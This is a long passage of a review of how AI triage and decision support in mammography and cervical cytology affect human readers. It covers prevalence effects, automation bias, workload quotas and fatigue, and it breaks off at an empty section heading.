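Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, showed radiologists grey shapes on sections of mammograms, for half a second each, to represent lesions. The radiologists then adjusted a second shape until it matched the one they had seen. Among the 13 who finished, the perceived shape shifted 13% of the way towards the previous one. Untrained students showed a similar bias. The bias occurred only when the two shapes were alike and appeared in nearby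 positions, and shapes seen more than ten seconds earlier still had an effect.

On a filtered list, more exams contain something suspicious, so a doubtful spot will more often follow a similar one. But readers spend about a minute on each exam, so much of the bias may have faded by the time they reach the next spot. The bias also does not depend on how hard the earlier lesion was.

In a second experiment, reported in *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms*, Alamudun, Paulus and colleagues (2018) tracked the eyes of three radiologists and seven trainees as they read 100 real mammography exams, half of which showed cancer. They measured how complicated a path the eyes took over each exam, then tried to predict the reader's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the current exam alone scored an average of 0.51. Adding the reader's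 eye movements and decision from the previous exam, and the breast density in that exam, raised the average to 0.54 and improved the score for eight of the ten readers.

That gain is slight and the group was small. Alamudun and colleagues also did not examine whether the influence of earlier cases made readers less accurate. It may be possible to find out from existing records of the English screening trial, using a long reading time as a rough sign that an exam was difficult. When the two readers worked in opposite orders, the same exam could follow a quick one for one reader and a slow one for the other.

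## Does a higher share of abnormal cases change how readers decide?

Filtering also makes cancer more common among the exams that remain. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so readers of a filtered list might catch more of the cancers and recall more healthy women. However, most experiments behind this prediction compared 50% prevalence with a few per cent, whereas a breast-screening filter raises prevalence by about one percentage point.

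### Weapons in simulated luggage

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked untrained volunteers to search for an object against a noisy background, roughly as a baggage screener would. The volunteers found a far smaller share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one than when 50% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that in later experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when only the prevalence changed.

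In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) had 15 volunteers look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, each containing 18 objects. Each volunteer searched 300 bags at each of three prevalence levels and learned after every bag whether their answer was right.

| Bags with a weapon | Weapons missed | Mean time on bags without a weapon |
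|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15% | 1.2 seconds |
| 50% | 6% | 1.5 seconds |
| 94% | 2% | 2.7 seconds |

Discrimination (d′) was 3.6 at both the lowest and highest prevalence, so the volunteers were no better at telling weapons from hair dryers when weapons were common. They did need less evidence to report a weapon, and they searched longer before giving up. In the multiple-decision model, these are shifts in the criterion and the quitting threshold. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also found that people look at fewer objects in an image when targets are rare.

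*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce these misses. Neither having two people search together nor forcing people to respond more slowly helped. The only method that worked was interrupting the search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and the volunteers received feedback. The volunteers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

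People seem to form their estimate of prevalence slowly. Wolfe and Van Wert varied the prevalence from 100% down to zero and back over 1,000 bags. The volunteers' behaviour lagged behind, and the size of the lag suggested they were averaging over about four dozen bags. Telling people the odds has less effect. In a second experiment, Ishibashi and colleagues showed a reliable cue before each bag. When 20% of all bags held a weapon, volunteers searched longer after a cue that meant a 50% chance than after one that meant 6%, but they missed about as many weapons. A briefing about a filtered list might therefore make readers search longer without making them miss fewer cancers.

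Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers used a much stricter criterion when targets were rare, with an average difference of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Professionals (radiologists and airport security officers) did not differ reliably from novices. The smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the average is probably too high.

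### Radiologists and rare disease

Few studies have tested the effect on medical readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite two that found it in their review of enriched test sets. Egglin and Feinstein found it when readers looked for clots in pulmonary arteriograms, which are X-rays of the lung arteries taken after a dye injection, and Kundel found it with lung nodules on chest X-rays.

Kundel attributed the effect to a change in criterion. The formula for d′ assumes that normal and abnormal cases vary equally. If the abnormal cases vary more, d′ will appear to rise whenever the reader becomes stricter, even with no change in skill. This could explain why one baggage experiment found some evidence of a higher d′ when targets were rare.

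Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence, between 2% and 28%, on AUC for a range of abnormalities on chest X-rays. AUC does not depend on where readers set their criterion. As Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) note in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Gur's team re-analysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a change in criterion. Gur's data therefore do not contradict the baggage experiments.

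Evans and colleagues also tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an American hospital's regular screening list, under invented names. Fourteen radiologists shared the list, and each added exam went to only one of them. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 exams in a laboratory session, knowing they were in a study.

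The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy exams in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The change in criterion explains only part of this gap. By the formula, d′ was 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 in the clinic. A stricter criterion alone would have raised misses from 12% to about 17% as false alarms fell from 27% to 20%. Kundel's explanation does not account for the lower d′ in the clinic, because it predicts a higher one. Chance might explain the discrepancy, since a change in criterion alone would fit the clinical result if there had been five fewer false alarms among the 50 healthy exams. Pooling 14 radiologists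 with different criteria also lowers the clinical d′ somewhat.

The laboratory setting may also have helped readers find more cancers. The session took about three hours, or 1.8 minutes per exam, which is slower than screening in Norway or Germany. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. They acknowledge that the comparison mixes prevalence with setting, and argue that no ethical or practical design could separate the two at these prevalence levels. The study is good evidence that radiologists miss cancers in the clinic that they can find elsewhere, but the 18-point gap is probably an upper limit on the effect of prevalence alone.

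### From 0.6% to 1.4%

Clearing the exams that PRAIM's software tagged as normal would have raised prevalence from 0.62% to 1.42%. In a 2025 editorial quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, Wolfe estimated that if software cleared half of the exams in North America, prevalence would rise from 0.4% to "only 0.8%". The likely effect on readers depends on whether they respond to the difference in percentage points or to the ratio.

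If the effect depends on the change in percentage points, it should be negligible. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by 0.054 standard deviations for each additional percentage point between the two conditions. At that rate, a rise of 0.8 points would shift it by 0.04 standard deviations, about a fortieth of the average shift in the experiments.

If the ratio matters, the effect could be substantial. In the simple model with two bell curves, a reader who wants to keep the best balance between misses and false alarms should lower the criterion by

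ln(k) / d′,

where k is the factor by which the odds of cancer have risen. In PRAIM the odds rose 2.3 times. For the Norwegian first reader described earlier, whose d′ was 2.46, the criterion should fall by 0.34. Sensitivity would then rise from 69% to 79%, and false alarms would double from 2.4% to 5.0% of healthy women.

People adjust less than they should under this rule. The volunteers in the luggage experiment should have shifted their criterion by about 1.5 between 6% and 94% prevalence, but they shifted it by 0.9, three-fifths as much. If the Norwegian reader adjusted to the same degree, sensitivity would rise to about 75% and false alarms to 3.8%.

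Neither extrapolation is safe. Caruso and colleagues compared conditions whose prevalence differed by 25 to 48 percentage points, and few of the studies went below 1%. Evans and colleagues tripled the prevalence on the clinic's list, from about 0.3% to 1%, when they inserted their cases. They judged this change too small to affect the radiologists but did not test that assumption.

Data from the video game Airport Scanner suggest that small differences in frequency can matter when targets are extremely rare. Players searched bags for 78 kinds of prohibited item. They found 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see, so frequency may not explain the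 whole gap.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs apply this result to individual signs of cancer. Architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. Even if a filter with the German proportions kept every such exam, they would make up no more than about 0.12% of the exams readers see, which is still in the range where players missed most of the targets.

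Readers may also fail to notice the change. A reader who judges prevalence from the last 48 exams would see no cancer about three-quarters of the time before filtering and half the time afterwards. The difference would become clearer over several months, especially to readers who attend the meetings where colleagues discuss biopsy results.

### When a lower criterion is justified

The filter removes the exams that look most normal to the software, whereas the calculation based on the ratio assumes it removes normal exams at random. If the removed exams also look most normal to the reader, filtering does not make cancer more likely in any given exam that remains. A doubtful shadow that had a 3% chance of being cancer before filtering still has a 3% chance afterwards, so a reader would be wrong to recall more of these women because cancers had become more common on the list.

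A lower criterion makes sense only to the extent that the software detects something the reader does not. Exams that are hard for software only partly overlap with those that are hard for people, so some reduction is probably justified, but less than the full 0.34.

Like the error rate per exam, the false-alarm rate can rise without any change in the reader. If software clears 600 healthy women out of 1,000 screened and none of them is among the Norwegian reader's 24 false alarms, the false-alarm rate among the healthy women left to read rises from 2.4% to 6.1%. To detect a prevalence effect, researchers would need to compare decisions on the same exams, or at least count recalls per woman screened. Even then, other changes can affect the comparison, such as the software support radiologists had while reading in the AITIC trial.

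### Screening without immediate feedback

Most laboratory volunteers learn at once whether they were right, but screening readers do not. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that such feedback can reverse the effect of prevalence. Volunteers judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through. They became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback after each answer, but called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they did not.

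Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms. If readers behaved like the volunteers without feedback, filtering would have the opposite of the expected effect. As suspicious exams became more common, readers would require more evidence before recalling a woman and might miss more cancers.

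A full reversal seems unlikely in mammography. Reading a mammogram is more like visual search than like judging a single dot, and in most of the visual search experiments reviewed by Caruso and colleagues, removing feedback weakened or eliminated the shift but did not reverse it. In one of these experiments, neither novices nor experts looking for cancerous blood cells changed their criterion significantly when targets were rare and they received no feedback.

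This makes a large prevalence effect in a filtered clinic less likely. It also makes it harder to attribute the 30% miss rate reported by Evans and colleagues to prevalence, since the clinic's radiologists got little immediate feedback on the exams they passed as normal. The rise in prevalence from filtering alone will probably lead to slightly more recalls and slightly fewer misses, with little or no change in d′.

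### Knowing that software passed the case on

Readers of a filtered list also know that software checked each exam and did not clear it. In the same editorial, Wolfe wondered whether they might therefore behave as if prevalence were much higher than it is. If they did, the small rise in actual prevalence would be a poor predictor of their decisions.

Radiologists respond to what they believe software has concluded. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers gave radiologists incorrect diagnostic categories presented as AI suggestions. Accuracy dropped sharply at every level of experience. A later study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, found this kind of bias in 41.7% of judgements by the least experienced readers and 30.0% by the most experienced. When the software also showed a heat map of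 the areas behind its recommendation, the overall rate was 17.8%, about half the rate without the map.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study from Nottingham, examined the marks that software puts on mammograms. Ten experienced readers from the English screening programme read 60 mammograms without the software and again with it six weeks later. The software outlined any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy exams that it had marked as suspicious.

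When the software missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without software to 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. This is expected if readers take the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is there.

Surprisingly, readers recalled fewer healthy women when the software had wrongly marked something, with median specificity rising from 21% without software to 39% with it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct marks did not change where or how long readers looked. These results do not support the idea that software warnings make readers recall women more readily. But each group had only 14 exams, and every reader used the software in the second round. If readers had become stricter by then for some other reason, they would also have found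 fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

The fall in sensitivity does not apply directly to a filtered list, because a filter would clear many of the cancers that the software scores lowest, and no reader would see them. The risk remains for cancers in exams that the software passes on with no mark or with a mark in the wrong place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, suggests how this could happen. With the software, the radiologists looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, according to Hall. Their AUC improved. Concentrating on fewer areas helps when the software has marked the right one, but it could lead readers to miss a cancer that the software has not marked.

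Marks may also affect reading time. In the Nottingham study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on exams without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Exams with more marks may have been more complicated. A department could also run a filter without showing marks. Readers would then know that the software had not cleared the exam, but not what had stopped it or where to look. They could not quickly check and dismiss a marked speck of calcium, and might spend longer searching the whole breast.

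## What do pathology and cervical smear screening show?

Laboratories that read cervical smears have used software to direct people's attention since 2003, so regulators had to rewrite the daily quota. In a smear test, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, searches the slide for abnormal cells under a microscope. Screeners can report a normal slide themselves, but in the United States a pathologist must confirm any slide the screener thinks may be abnormal.

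### Two ways to share the work with software

*Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* distinguishes systems that screen slides without a human from interactive systems that guide the screener. An archiving device belongs to the first type. It scores each slide and files the lowest-risk ones as normal without human review. The Córdoba trial used the same arrangement for mammograms.

A guided device leaves every slide with the screener but chooses which parts to show. It scans the slide and picks out the cells that look most suspicious. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* explains that the device then steers a motorised microscope to each chosen spot. Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System selects 22 fields of view, using features such as the size and staining of the cell nuclei. Its rival, the FocalPoint GS, selects 10. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in the selected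 fields, the slide is classed as normal and the rest goes unexamined. If anything looks abnormal, the screener has to examine the whole slide in a full manual review.

A guided device therefore filters within each slide, so screeners spend less time searching and more time judging doubtful cells, much as a radiologist does with a filtered list. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* lists decreased fatigue among the benefits of such systems, but the studies of screeners' workload measured speed and accuracy, and only one surveyed screeners about how they felt.

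### A limit of 100 slides

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. The federal law that followed in 1988 led to a limit of 100 slides a day. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) calls this limit a linchpin of the new regulations. Current rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, require screeners to spread 100 slides over at least eight hours. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50.

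The regulation sets 100 slides as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories to use it as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on a recheck of 10% of the slides that the screener called negative, and reassess it at least every six months. But a laboratory inspector told Paxton that 95% to 99% of screeners have the maximum as their personal limit.

The figure of 100 came from expert opinion, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official. The online reference PathologyOutlines lists lower daily limits of 32 slides in the United Kingdom, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. New York currently allows 80 cervical slides a day, and the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising that to 100.

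The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day when it approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003, and up to 170 for the FocalPoint GS in 2008. The ThinPrep trial involved only eight screeners. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, point out that none of them screened at the highest daily rates in the trial's results. The highest average, 230 slides a day, came from a screener who examined about 129 slides in 4.5 hours a day, which the investigators scaled up to eight hours. The highest single figure, 320, was the best hourly rate multiplied by eight. Both calculations ignore the fatigue that a daily limit is supposed to guard against, because they assume that a screener works as fast in the eighth hour as in the first.

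### Counting half a slide

The device makers' instructions gave the new limits but not how to count a slide that a person had only partly examined. Laboratories and government inspectors counted these slides differently, and in July 2010 the FDA issued a common rule. Gutierrez converts the rule into minutes per slide by dividing an eight-hour day by 100 slides.

| What the screener examined | Counts as | Time implied |
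|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

The total may not exceed 100. If a share f of the slides needs a full manual review after the selected fields, the largest number a screener may examine in a day is

100 / (0.5 + f).

If no slides need a full review, the limit is still 200 slides. If 20% need one, it drops to 142. The 2003 limit allowed up to 200 slides with that same mix. Under the new rule, those slides count as 140, which is 40% over the maximum of 100.

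This formula adjusts automatically to a harder caseload. If an archiving device removed every slide that a screener could pass from the selected fields alone, each remaining slide would count as 1.5 and the limit would fall to 66 slides, whereas a mammography quota that counts every exam as one would stay the same.

The weights are still rough. Paxton reports that some in the field argue a slide that gets a full review should count as 1 in total instead of 1.5, because the screener has already formed an impression of it. The studies used to set the device limits also recorded only the hours worked and the number of slides of each type, not the time spent on each slide.

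The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later timed 102 screeners. According to Gutierrez, the median time for a full manual review roughly supported the limit of 100, but a limit based on the slowest quarter of reviews might have to be lower. Gutierrez proposed giving each screener personal weights, which the imaging system would update from the previous two to four weeks of work. This would suit naturally slow or fast screeners, but screeners could also raise their quotas by starting to rush. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a set range, which would limit the problem.

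### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh and colleagues tested how pace affected three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory, who examined 9,667 slides with the ThinPrep system over eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual speed for the first three weeks and as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. For the last two, they aimed for about 15% more than that. Colleagues rescreened every slide. The table compares the first phase with the last. Its counted workload figures were calculated by applying the FDA's rule to the published figures.

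| Measure | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Counted workload per day | 66 | 83 |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| High-grade lesions found | 0.9% | 0.7%, not significant |
| Misses, as a share of abnormal slides | 3.8% | 7.0%, P = 0.08 |

Even in the fastest phase, the average counted workload was below the legal maximum of 100. For the mix of slides in the first phase, the FDA's weights allow 3.6 minutes per slide, but the screeners took 5.0 when nobody was hurrying them. The rule therefore permits a much faster pace than they found comfortable.

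The accuracy results are less solid than the paper suggests. The three screeners' counts for the last phase add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%, but the paper gives the combined total as 300, or 9.7%. The fall from 10.4% is statistically significant with the lower count (P is about 0.02) but not with the higher one. Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled the number of misses, reasoning that rescreening catches only about 30% of them, and then found the increase highly significant. But multiplying the counts by three adds no evidence, so the P = 0.08 from the original counts is the better guide.

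Much of the drop in abnormal slides was in the mildest category, atypical cells. Laboratories can test these samples for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. On the published counts, the screeners found about 32 HPV-positive atypical slides per 1,000 at their usual speed and 33 in the fastest phase. HPV-negative atypical slides, which are much less likely to matter, fell from 35 per 1,000 to 24. The doubt about the totals affects these rates but not the pattern. The screeners had apparently adopted a stricter criterion and mainly stopped flagging harmless slides, as mammography readers did late in a session.

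The screeners' own accounts fit this. They told interviewers that they had begun to treat minor changes as normal and had stopped looking outside the 22 fields. Two used a timer to keep pace. They sometimes could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They needed frequent rests, became unfriendly to colleagues and felt guilty about thinking less about the patients. All three said they could not work at that speed routinely, although they had been comfortable in the first phase.

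This is unusually direct evidence of strain, but it comes from three people who knew their speed was under study. They all went through the phases in the same order, so tiredness built up over weeks could have added to the effect of speed. The slides were an ordinary mix throughout, so the experiment shows what may happen when managers raise the pace but doesn't test the effect of a harder caseload.

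Elsheikh (2015) reports that a similar study of three screeners using the FocalPoint GS found the same changes. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) found no significant difference in relative sensitivity between the two systems across three large prospective trials.

Elsheikh also summarises a review by Renshaw of studies that compared the ThinPrep system with manual screening. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the system helped screeners detect more high-grade lesions, but above 103 that advantage disappeared. The exact cut-offs are not very reliable because the studies counted every slide as one and mostly compared different laboratories.

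Elsheikh notes that in most of the slides that screeners wrongly passed as normal, abnormal cells were visible in at least one of the fields the software selected. The screeners had dismissed them, which in the multiple-decision model is a failure of the criterion rather than the search. Readers who work faster through a filtered list could make the same kind of error, because software would again have done much of the selecting.

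### A lower limit from the profession

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 counted slides per screener per day, along with breaks and a cap on screening hours. A slide counts as one and a half if it gets a full review and as half if it doesn't, so with full reviews on 20% of slides, 70 counted slides equal 100 actual slides. The screeners in Indianapolis were at 66 when they worked at their usual speed.

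To stop screeners from saving time by skipping full reviews, the society also recommended that they fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the share found to be abnormal, whichever is higher. But a screener who misses more abnormal slides reports a lower abnormality rate, which lowers the required number of full reviews. In the fastest phase of the Indianapolis study, screeners found fewer abnormalities but would still have met the requirement, which would have been about 17%, because they averaged 20%.

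### The same rule meets newer software

The FDA authorised a more advanced guided system, Hologic's Genius, in 2024. It photographs the entire slide, and an algorithm presents selected cells in a gallery with 30 main images and up to 30 more. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a test in which twelve pairs of screeners and pathologists at four laboratories reviewed 1,994 slides. Three pairs reviewed each slide. They read the slides three times, at least two weeks apart, first by ordinary microscope, then with the older ThinPrep system and finally with Genius. About 36% of the slides with a usable result were abnormal, far more than in routine screening.

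Sensitivity for high-grade lesions and cancer was 81.5% with Genius and 74.0% by microscope, but specificity fell from 97.2% to 94.8%. Discrimination, calculated as d′, was 2.53 with Genius and 2.56 without it, so the software appears to have made readers more willing to call a slide high-grade but no better at telling slides apart. The same is true at the three milder cut-offs. With either method, pairs called a high-grade lesion completely normal in 23 of 762 reviews.

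The screeners' median time per slide with Genius ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. The FDA found almost no relationship between a screener's speed and sensitivity, and concluded that review time had not affected performance. But this compares twelve people who each chose their own pace, so it does not show what would happen if one of them had to work faster, which the Indianapolis study tested. The slowest screener had the highest sensitivity (98.0%) and by far the lowest specificity (72.6%), so differences in how readily screeners called a slide abnormal could easily have hidden an effect of speed.

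Hologic's instructions, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), keep the counting rule from 2010. Each review with Genius counts as half a slide, so a screener may do 200 reviews a day. Federal rules require laboratories to follow such instructions, so the instructions for each new device can change the quota in practice.

The old weights fit the new system less well. With ThinPrep, a doubtful slide needed a full review and counted as 1.5. With Genius, a screener in doubt can inspect the rest of the slide on the screen, and the review still counts as 0.5. Only a return to the glass slide adds to the total. One screener in the FDA's test finished 5% of slides within 41 seconds and took more than 644 seconds on another 5%, yet digital reviews of either length count the same. If an archiving device removed the easy slides, the limit with Genius could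 stay near 200 while the average slide took longer.

*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much longer screeners take per case when more of the cases are abnormal. At a large commercial laboratory in Texas, two pairs of screeners and pathologists reviewed 1,500 consecutive cases, of which only 6% had originally been diagnosed as abnormal. Screeners averaged 65 seconds per case with Genius. In the FDA's test, where more than a third of the slides were abnormal, the median of the twelve median times was about 100 seconds. The laboratories and screeners were different, but the size of the gap is in line with the longer reading times for difficult mammograms.

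### Pathologists already read a filtered list

In cervical screening, human screeners filtered the pathologist's caseload long before software did. They report most normal slides themselves and pass on the rest. At the Texas laboratory, pathologists saw 153 of the 1,500 cases when the screeners used the ThinPrep system. If those included all 87 cases with an abnormal original diagnosis, prevalence on the pathologists' list was 57%, compared with less than 2% on a filtered mammography list.

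When the screeners used Genius, they passed 247 cases to pathologists, 61% more than without it. Murphy and colleagues report that the average time per case, including any pathologist's review, fell from 138 seconds to 70. Nearly all of that saving was in the screeners' time. Pathologists needed 36 seconds per case instead of 55, but they had more cases to review, so their total time rose from about 2.3 hours to 2.5. A guided device can therefore halve the first reader's work while slightly increasing the second's, much as replacing one mammography reader with software creates more arbitration.

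Accuracy is harder to judge from this study. The reviews with Genius matched the original diagnosis in 91.5% of cases, and those with the ThinPrep system in 94.8%. The comparison probably favoured the ThinPrep system because the laboratory normally used it. Reviewers recognised 74 of the 87 abnormal cases with Genius and 66 with the ThinPrep system, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the investigators work for Hologic.

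The American slide limit does not protect pathologists from a heavy caseload of mostly difficult slides that others have already screened. It covers the first examination of slides, most of which are normal. Under the regulation in the eCFR, supervising pathologists who also screen slides do not have to count slides that someone else has already examined or any slides of solid tissue.

England could see larger savings in staff time. A model in *BMJ Open* estimated that AI-assisted reading would cut the laboratory time needed to review and report cervical slides by almost 70%, according to the British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology*. The Texas results suggest that this projected saving depends on whose time the model includes.

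### Biopsies

A slide quota would be harder to apply to tissue pathology, because the time per case varies so much. Krupinski describes a study by Randell and colleagues, who filmed four pathologists specialising in the digestive system as they worked through 41 cases. The average case took 7 minutes, but times ranged from 1 to 56 minutes. The pathologists spent about two-thirds of the time looking at slides and 22% dictating their findings.

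These 41 cases show how uneven the work is, but not whether pathologists become less accurate as the day goes on or the workload grows. The pupil measurements by Brunyé and colleagues do not settle this either, because they reflect the effort of reading single cases. Both studies are much smaller than the radiology research.

Software can now search digitised biopsies for cancer. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis* (Hunter, Hindocha and Lee, 2022) cites a model that detected lung cancer with an AUC of 0.97 and mentions a commercial system for prostate biopsies. The AUC measures only the software's performance, so we cannot use it to predict how long pathologists would spend on the slides left for them or how many cancers they would find.

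Because the times vary so widely, the gap between cases cleared and work saved could be even larger for biopsies than for mammograms. For example, a pathologist who reads 60 cases a day at an average of 7 minutes each works for 7 hours. If software cleared the easier half, and those cases averaged 3 minutes, the other 30 would average 11 minutes and take 5.5 hours. The software would have removed 50% of the cases but only 21% of the work. If the department then refilled the list to 60 with cases as difficult as the remaining 30, the day would last 11 hours.

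## Does removing easy cases relieve fatigue or add to the load?

With the same filter, that pathologist would work either five and a half hours a day or eleven, depending on whether the department replaced the removed cases. The difference is smaller in mammography, because slow exams take less than twice as long as quick ones, but the effect on fatigue still depends heavily on what fills the freed time.

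### Four versions of one list

The table starts with 100 ordinary exams and applies PRAIM's mean reading times of 39 seconds for exams tagged normal and 67 seconds for the rest. The last column uses referral to a consensus conference as a rough measure of doubt. In Germany, an exam is referred if at least one radiologist finds it suspicious. By the counts Eisemann and colleagues published, 5% of the exams tagged normal and 20% of the others went to a conference.

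| List | Exams | Slower exams | Reading time | Exams going to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 43 | 85 minutes | 12 |
| Filtered, not refilled | 43 | 43 | 48 minutes | 9 |
| Filtered, refilled to the original time | 76 | 76 | 85 minutes | 16 |
| Filtered, refilled to 100 exams | 100 | 100 | 112 minutes | 20 |

These figures are only illustrative. They assume that readers keep a constant speed, although readers usually speed up during a session, and that they would read the slower exams the same way if they read nothing else.

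If the department doesn't replace the 57 quick exams, the reader does the same 43 slow exams as before and has 37 minutes free. The reader can end up more tired only if reading the quick exams was more restful than whatever they do with the free time.

Refilling the list to 85 minutes keeps screen time the same but adds 33 slow exams. This would make little difference to a reader who tires with time at the screen, but would be much more tiring for one who tires with each hard decision. Refilling to 100 exams makes the session 31% longer and more than doubles the number of slow exams.

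Departments have strong reasons to refill the list. Nash and colleagues put the United Kingdom's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. In the United States, according to *Radiologist burnout*, many practices tie pay to a measure of output that ignores case complexity. Under such a scheme, a reader who handled only the 43 slow exams would earn less than half as much for the list, and would need 112 minutes to earn what used to take 85.

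The time saved may also go to work other than screening. In the Norwegian centres that Hovda and colleagues surveyed, screen reading took 5% to 21% of radiologists' time, so saving 43% of that would free 2% to 9% of the working week. A radiologist who spent that time on biopsies, or on women called back for tests, would be replacing routine exams with harder work, even though the screening list was shorter.

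### Monotony and effort

Removing easy cases could relieve fatigue by reducing eye strain. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton cite a systematic review by Stec and colleagues in which about 35% of radiologists reported it. Spending 37 fewer minutes at a screen should help them, though this is an inference.

A larger claim is that routine exams wear readers down. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that triage could relieve burnout by letting radiologists concentrate on complex or ambiguous cases. This is a prediction, and any relief would vary widely, since the same review cites studies in which software correctly identified from 17% to 91% of normal mammograms.

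Removing easy cases is also supposed to give readers more time for each hard one, but whether it does depends on the department. A reader who kept the full 85 minutes for the 43 slow exams would have almost two minutes for each. If the department refilled the list, the reader would have no more time per exam than before.

Expert readers in England showed no significant loss of sensitivity across 200 mostly normal exams, which is some evidence that monotony does not quickly harm their performance. They may still have felt tired or bored, but the data cover only their decisions and reading times.

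Laboratory volunteers report more fatigue when a task is harder. *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* compares easy and hard sessions of the same tasks. Fatigue ratings in the hard session were 25% higher for a multitasking simulation, 16% higher for a memory test and 14% higher for a test of sustained attention.

But the easy version of the attention test, which was deliberately repetitive, produced the same average rating (0.40) as the hard version of the simulation. Dull work may therefore tire people about as much as demanding work. However, time on task could explain part of the attention test's high rating if the volunteers did it later in the session.

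The extra fatigue from the hard session was gone by the final baseline task, when the average rating was 0.26 after the hard session and 0.27 after the easy one. The baseline task may have let people recover, which would support the idea that easy exams act as pauses. The earlier ratings may also have reflected momentary effort rather than lasting fatigue.

*Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* explains that the overload theory calls for rest and the underload theory for a more engaging task. Removing easy cases makes the list more engaging and frees time that can be used for rest. A shorter list should therefore help whichever theory is right, but a list refilled with difficult cases should help only if underload was the problem.

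*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that lack of sleep seems to worsen the decline in attention on demanding tasks. A reader who faced a refilled list of slow exams after a night on call would be doing demanding work while short of sleep.

### Do easy exams work as pauses?

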